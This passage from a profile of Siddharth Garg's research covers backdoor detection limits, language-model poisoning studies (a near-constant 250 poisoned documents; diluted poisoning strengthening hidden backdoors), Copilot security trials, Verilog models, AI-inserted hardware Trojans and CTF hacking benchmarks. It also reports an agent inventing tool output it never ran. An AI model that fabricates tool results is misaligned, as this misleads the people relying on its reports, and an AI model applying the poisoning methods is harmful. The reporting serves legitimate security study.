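SafetyNets let the cloud see its client's data, which private inference prevents. The client and the cloud exchange masked numbers, so neither learns the other's data or weights. Additions and multiplications are fast this way, but a ReLU needs a much slower cryptographic method and can take up to 10,000 times as long as the layer before it. In *CryptoNAS* (2020), Ghodsi, Veldanda and colleagues therefore searched for the most accurate network with a limited number of ReLUs, and reported improvements of 3.4% in accuracy and 2.4 times in speed over earlier work. *DeepReDuce* (2021) instead removes whole layers of ReLUs from an existing network.

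### When detection is impossible

Fine-Pruning tries to disable a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. Many other defences try to detect backdoors. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, including Garg, asked in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) whether a detector could work against every possible backdoor.

They imagine a coin toss that decides whether the training data are clean or partly poisoned. The detector must determine which, and a blind guess is wrong half the time. A "universal" detector must keep its error rate below some limit *α* for every kind of clean data and every backdoor, provided that the clean and poisoned data overlap by no more than a small amount *β*.

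The theorem gives the detector generous help. It sees the training data themselves, where a real user sees only the weights, and it knows exactly how clean data are distributed. Even so, if the number of possible inputs is infinite, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible inputs is finite but very large, call it |*X*|, the training set must contain at least about

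*N* ≈ √(*β* × |*X*| × ln(1/2*α*))

examples before a universal detector becomes possible.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible images, and poisoned data over a secret one-thousandth of them. Every poisoned image could also be a clean one, so no single image reveals the attack. The only clue is that a smaller pool produces repeats sooner, and repeats become likely only when the sample size reaches about the square root of the pool size.

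Black-and-white images of digits have 784 pixels, so 2⁷⁸⁴ such images are possible, or about 10²³⁶. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, the detector would need more than 10¹¹⁶ training images. For a standard set of road-sign photographs, it would need more than 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴. The requirement is feasible only for very small tables of data, such as a classic one of flower measurements.

This is a worst-case result, and real photographs are far from evenly spread over all possible images. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific situations. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that its designer should expect an attacker who knows how it works. They also criticise almost all defence papers for testing only on backdoored models, and so never reporting how often the method raises a false alarm on a clean one.

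### Where backdoor research stands

Pichler and colleagues describe the field as a "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Much of the recent work is on language models, which learn from more text than anyone can check by hand.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. BadNets had measured poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that an attacker would need far more of it to affect a larger model. The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion weights, well below the size of leading models, and gibberish is fairly harmless, so it is less certain that the same number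 would be enough for a more dangerous backdoor in a bigger model.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that poisoned data that had little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor in small language models when combined with clean, contrasting examples. A likely reason is that the contrast teaches the model to behave badly only when the trigger is present, much as the clean images did in BadNets.

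## What does he work on now that AI writes code and designs chips?

Garg heads the EnSuRe (Energy-Aware, Secure and Reliable Computing) Research Group, whose recent work goes beyond those topics. ML Anthology's *Garg, Siddharth* lists 23 of his papers from machine learning conferences and journals, all but one from 2020 or later. Many continue his work on private inference and backdoors. Others cover classifiers that treat groups of people fairly, measures of image similarity that are hard to fool, and using machine learning to shrink a chip's logic.

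The index also lists a 2023 workshop paper by Garg, Karri and others on hiring bias in language models. According to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, the 2023 study of deepfake communities found that politicians, business leaders, religious figures and news anchors made up 22.3% of the listings for "facesets", the collections of face images that people use to make deepfakes.

Garg is also a co-investigator on Cryptolets, a $3.8 million National Science Foundation project led by his colleague Brandon Reagen. Running even a simple AI model on encrypted data takes more than ten minutes instead of milliseconds, according to NYU Tandon. The team will build a shared library of chip designs for computing on encrypted data, along with tools for combining several small chips into one system. The team also plans to help the winners of design competitions get their chips manufactured.

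Much of Garg's recent work with Karri and Dolan-Gavitt is about language models that write software, design chips or break into computer systems.

### Do AI assistants make code less secure?

GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggests code while a programmer types. It was trained on public code, which is full of bugs. Karri and Dolan-Gavitt, without Garg, were among the first to check the security of its suggestions, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021). The team wrote 89 unfinished programs that an obvious but careless completion could make insecure. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and checked every result for one particular weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

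In one case, Copilot had to write code that converts random numbers to text. Its code reserved space for 32 characters per number, but the text could be up to 47 characters long. The extra characters would overwrite neighbouring memory, and bugs of this type can let an attacker take control of a program.

Pearce and colleagues chose risky situations on purpose, so their 40% figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's code is insecure overall. They also had no human programmers do the same tasks, so there is no basis for saying whether Copilot was any worse than a person.

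In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), Garg, Dolan-Gavitt, Karri and others ran a randomised trial with computer science students. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 with an AI assistant and 29 without. They had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory mistakes are common and often serious. The assistant imitated Copilot and ran on OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model.

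The team found that automatic bug-finders were too unreliable for this task. Instead, three of the authors read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, which took about 22 hours. They counted a bug as severe if it belonged to one of the 25 most dangerous types on a standard list. For each student, they then calculated

bugs per line = bugs in valid functions / lines of code in valid functions

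where "valid" meant either that the function compiled or that it also passed basic tests.

To compare the groups, they borrowed a method from medicine called a non-inferiority test, which can show that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. The team set the limit at 10%. The test starts by assuming that the assistant does more harm than that,

*μ*(assisted) > 1.10 × *μ*(unassisted)

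where *μ* is a group's average number of severe bugs per line, and calculates how surprising the actual results would then be. For functions that compiled, the probability of results at least this favourable to the assistant was 0.04, just under the customary limit of 0.05. For functions that also passed the tests, it was 0.06, just over.

This is borderline evidence from a small trial. The paper's abstract concludes that language models do not introduce new security risks, which is too strong. The result also depends on what one counts. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function:

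| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe bugs in those functions | 290 | 451 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Functions that passed the basic tests | 84 | 124 |
| Severe bugs in those functions | 180 | 278 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.14 | 2.24 |

The assisted students also finished many more functions, so they produced more severe bugs in total.

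As the table shows, students working without AI averaged 2.09 severe bugs per function that compiled. Both studies can be right because Copilot's suggestions were often insecure, but so was the code that students wrote themselves. Sandoval and colleagues also traced the bugs in the assisted group's programs. People had written 60% of the lines and 63% of the bugs, so the human and AI code were about equally buggy.

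The assistant still affected which mistakes people made. In one common bug, the program stored a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, which can leave it using memory it has already released. Of the 24 assisted students whose final code contained this bug, 17 had first seen it in a suggestion. Assisted students who accepted the most suggestions containing bugs also tended to have the most bugs in their final code.

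Professional programmers might do better than students at spotting bad suggestions, and other languages prevent many of these memory errors. The models have also changed a great deal. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that newer versions of Copilot still produced insecure code. It cites an analysis that found security problems in 24.5% of the JavaScript samples Copilot generated in real GitHub projects. The review appeared in February 2025, so it is weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

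### VeriGen: teaching a model to write Verilog

Early code-writing models were much worse at Verilog than at popular languages like Python. Garg explained in an interview with NYU Tandon that "there's very little Verilog code on the Internet available for training".

VeriGen was an attempt to fix this by transfer learning. The team collected about 50,000 Verilog files from GitHub, removing duplicates and very large files, and extracted text from 70 textbooks. They then retrained five existing language models on this material. The largest, Salesforce's CodeGen, had 16 billion weights and took six days to retrain on three high-end processors.

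*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) tested the models on 17 problems, from a single wire to circuits that recognise a sequence of signals. Each problem came with three descriptions, from a brief comment to something close to finished code. The main results used ten attempts per description. An attempt counted as correct if the circuit passed a set of simulated tests.

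The retrained 16-billion-weight model got 41.9% right, against 35.4% for code-davinci-002, a commercial OpenAI model. NYU Tandon's announcement says in the same sentence that retraining raised accuracy from 1.09% to 27%, which is confusing until one knows that those two figures are averages over all five models. The paper's detailed results allow a more direct comparison:

| Correct circuits (%) | CodeGen before retraining | CodeGen after retraining | code-davinci-002 |
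|---|---|---|---|
| Basic problems | 4.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| Intermediate problems | 2.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Advanced problems | 0.9 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| Average of the three levels | 2.8 | 41.9 | 35.4 |

The best model went from 2.8% to 41.9%, a bigger improvement than the one NYU advertised. The averages give each level equal weight, though there were only four basic problems and eight intermediate ones. If every problem counted equally, the scores would be about 37% and 30%. The reported scores are also best-case, since the team used whichever randomness setting worked best for each model at each level.

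The model did better on advanced problems than on intermediate ones, probably because it failed almost every attempt at three of the eight intermediate problems. It made 540 attempts at each of those three, and only one attempt in total passed.

The main results come from models trained only on the GitHub files. Adding the textbooks improved the largest model's score by just 1.4%.

VeriGen's lead over commercial models was short-lived. Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) compared it with newer systems in the journal version, *VeriGen*, using the same problems but allowing only one attempt at each. GPT-4 averaged about 0.53, GPT-3.5 about 0.41 and VeriGen about 0.40. But VeriGen was faster, taking about 2 seconds per answer compared with GPT-4's 10, and anyone could download it. Thakur and colleagues point out that a company that relies on a commercial model can lose access to it, as had already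 happened with code-davinci-002.

Garg told NYU Tandon that training on a specific task can bring an "orders of magnitude reduction in the size of the model". The university also said VeriGen could run on a standard laptop. That seems doubtful for the largest version, whose weights alone take about 30 gigabytes of memory, but more plausible for the smaller ones.

NYU Tandon also called VeriGen the first specialised model successfully trained to write Verilog. Karri and others had built one called DAVE in 2020, but it learned from artificial examples that followed fixed templates and did not generalise to new problems. By December 2025, the survey *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) listed more than 20 Verilog models. Garg's team has since made an improved family called CL Verilog and given it to the chip companies Qualcomm and NXP to evaluate.

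### VeriThoughts: checking a circuit on every input

An incorrect circuit could pass the simulated tests in VeriGen because they didn't always cover every input. A complete check of one small memory circuit among the 17 problems would have needed 2¹⁴ (16,384) test inputs, so the team tried only some of them.

Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025), in *VeriThoughts*, a paper Garg co-wrote with Karri and others, used formal verification instead, which proves mathematically that two circuits behave identically. They used it to build a collection of about 20,000 training examples, as follows:

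1. They took an existing Verilog design, *V*.
2. A Google model, Gemini, wrote a question to which *V* would be a correct answer.
3. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, answered the question without seeing *V*. The team kept its new design, *V*\*, and the reasoning that led to it.
4. A program combined the two designs into one circuit that compares their outputs. A SAT solver then searched for an input *x* with *V*(*x*) ≠ *V*\*(*x*). If no such input exists, the designs are equivalent.

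Garg used the same kind of solver in 2015 to break camouflaged chips. In this work, an input for which the two designs produce different outputs reveals a mistake in a training example.

The team examined 100 examples by hand to see how well this worked. They found no errors in the 50 where the designs matched, though with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In the 50 that didn't match, the model-written question alone was wrong in 33, the new design alone in 8, and both in 9.

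Matching examples tended to be simpler. Their original designs were typically about 24 lines long, compared with about 50 for the others. A developer who kept only the matching examples would have cleaner training data but fewer hard problems.

The team also set aside 291 questions to benchmark other models, using the same proof-based check instead of simulated tests. Yubeaton and colleagues note that specialised Verilog models often do worse than leading commercial ones, the opposite of VeriGen's result three years earlier.

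### AI as a chip designer and a saboteur

In another NYU Tandon project, Chip-Chat, researchers designed a working microchip by describing what they wanted to GPT-4 in ordinary English. The university calls it the first functional chip made this way.

The same ability could help an attacker. Blocklove, Pearce and Karri, again without Garg, ran a two-year competition in which teams used AI to insert hardware Trojans into open-source chip designs. Some teams automated the whole process. NYU Tandon reports that two teams of undergraduates with very little knowledge of chip design or security produced flaws rated medium to high in severity on a standard scoring system.

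These Trojans are already in the design when it reaches the foundry, so split manufacturing would not keep them out. A check like the one in VeriThoughts could in principle find such a Trojan, even one that reacts to a single rare input, but only if the owner has a clean version of the design to compare with. A new design usually has no such version. If the reference design contains a Trojan, an exact copy of it will also pass the check.

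### Measuring how well AI can hack

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are security exercises in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden string, the "flag". They are useful for testing AI because a program can check the answer. Earlier studies of language models had used between 7 and 100 challenges, often with people helping the model.

In *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, including Garg, Karri and Dolan-Gavitt, built a larger set of challenges from NYU's past CSAW competitions. They started with 568 challenges and kept 200 from 2017 to 2023, after checking by hand that each one still worked.

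| Category | Challenges | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | Recover an encrypted message |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | Work out how a program functions without its source code |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | Take advantage of a flaw in a running program |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | Various tasks, including data analysis and mobile apps |
| Web | 19 | Find a weakness in a website |
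| Forensics | 15 | Recover hidden data from files or network records |

Of the 200 challenges, 125 come from CSAW's qualifying rounds and 75 from its finals, which are much harder. The model receives the same description and files that human contestants got, and can use standard security tools. Each challenge runs in its own isolated package of software. A model solves a challenge only by returning the correct flag, and partial progress earns no credit.

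Shao and colleagues tested five commercial and open language models. In 2025, a team including Karri and Dolan-Gavitt, but not Garg, presented EnIGMA, an AI agent with tools adapted for security work. Across 390 challenges from four benchmarks, it solved more than three times as many as earlier agents, according to NYU Tandon. The best model at the time of those experiments was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

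The EnIGMA paper also reports that the model sometimes made up the output of a tool it had not run, which the paper calls "soliloquizing". This has little effect on the score in a CTF challenge, because an invented flag is marked wrong. It would matter more in a real security audit, where nobody has the right answer to compare with.

Old competition problems are an imperfect measure of hacking ability. Solutions to many past challenges are public, so a newer model may have seen some in training. Meet Udeshi, an author of both NYU CTF Bench and EnIGMA, told NYU Tandon that such challenges aren't real-world problems but are "very good simulations". Shao and colleagues suggest that models could also train on the benchmark by attempting the challenges repeatedly and learning from their successes, which would make them better at attack as well as defence.

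### What Garg has said about AI

In NYU's announcements, Garg discusses particular tools and doesn't take a position on AI regulation or the risks of AI in general. He gave his clearest warning when discussing the 2020 work on privacy filters that secretly preserve a person's identity. He said the results "sound a note of caution" about using third-party privacy tools, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity. He was more optimistic about VeriGen and made the case for small, specialised models. A company can run such a model on its own machines without sending its chip designs to an outside supplier, though a downloaded model could still contain a backdoor.
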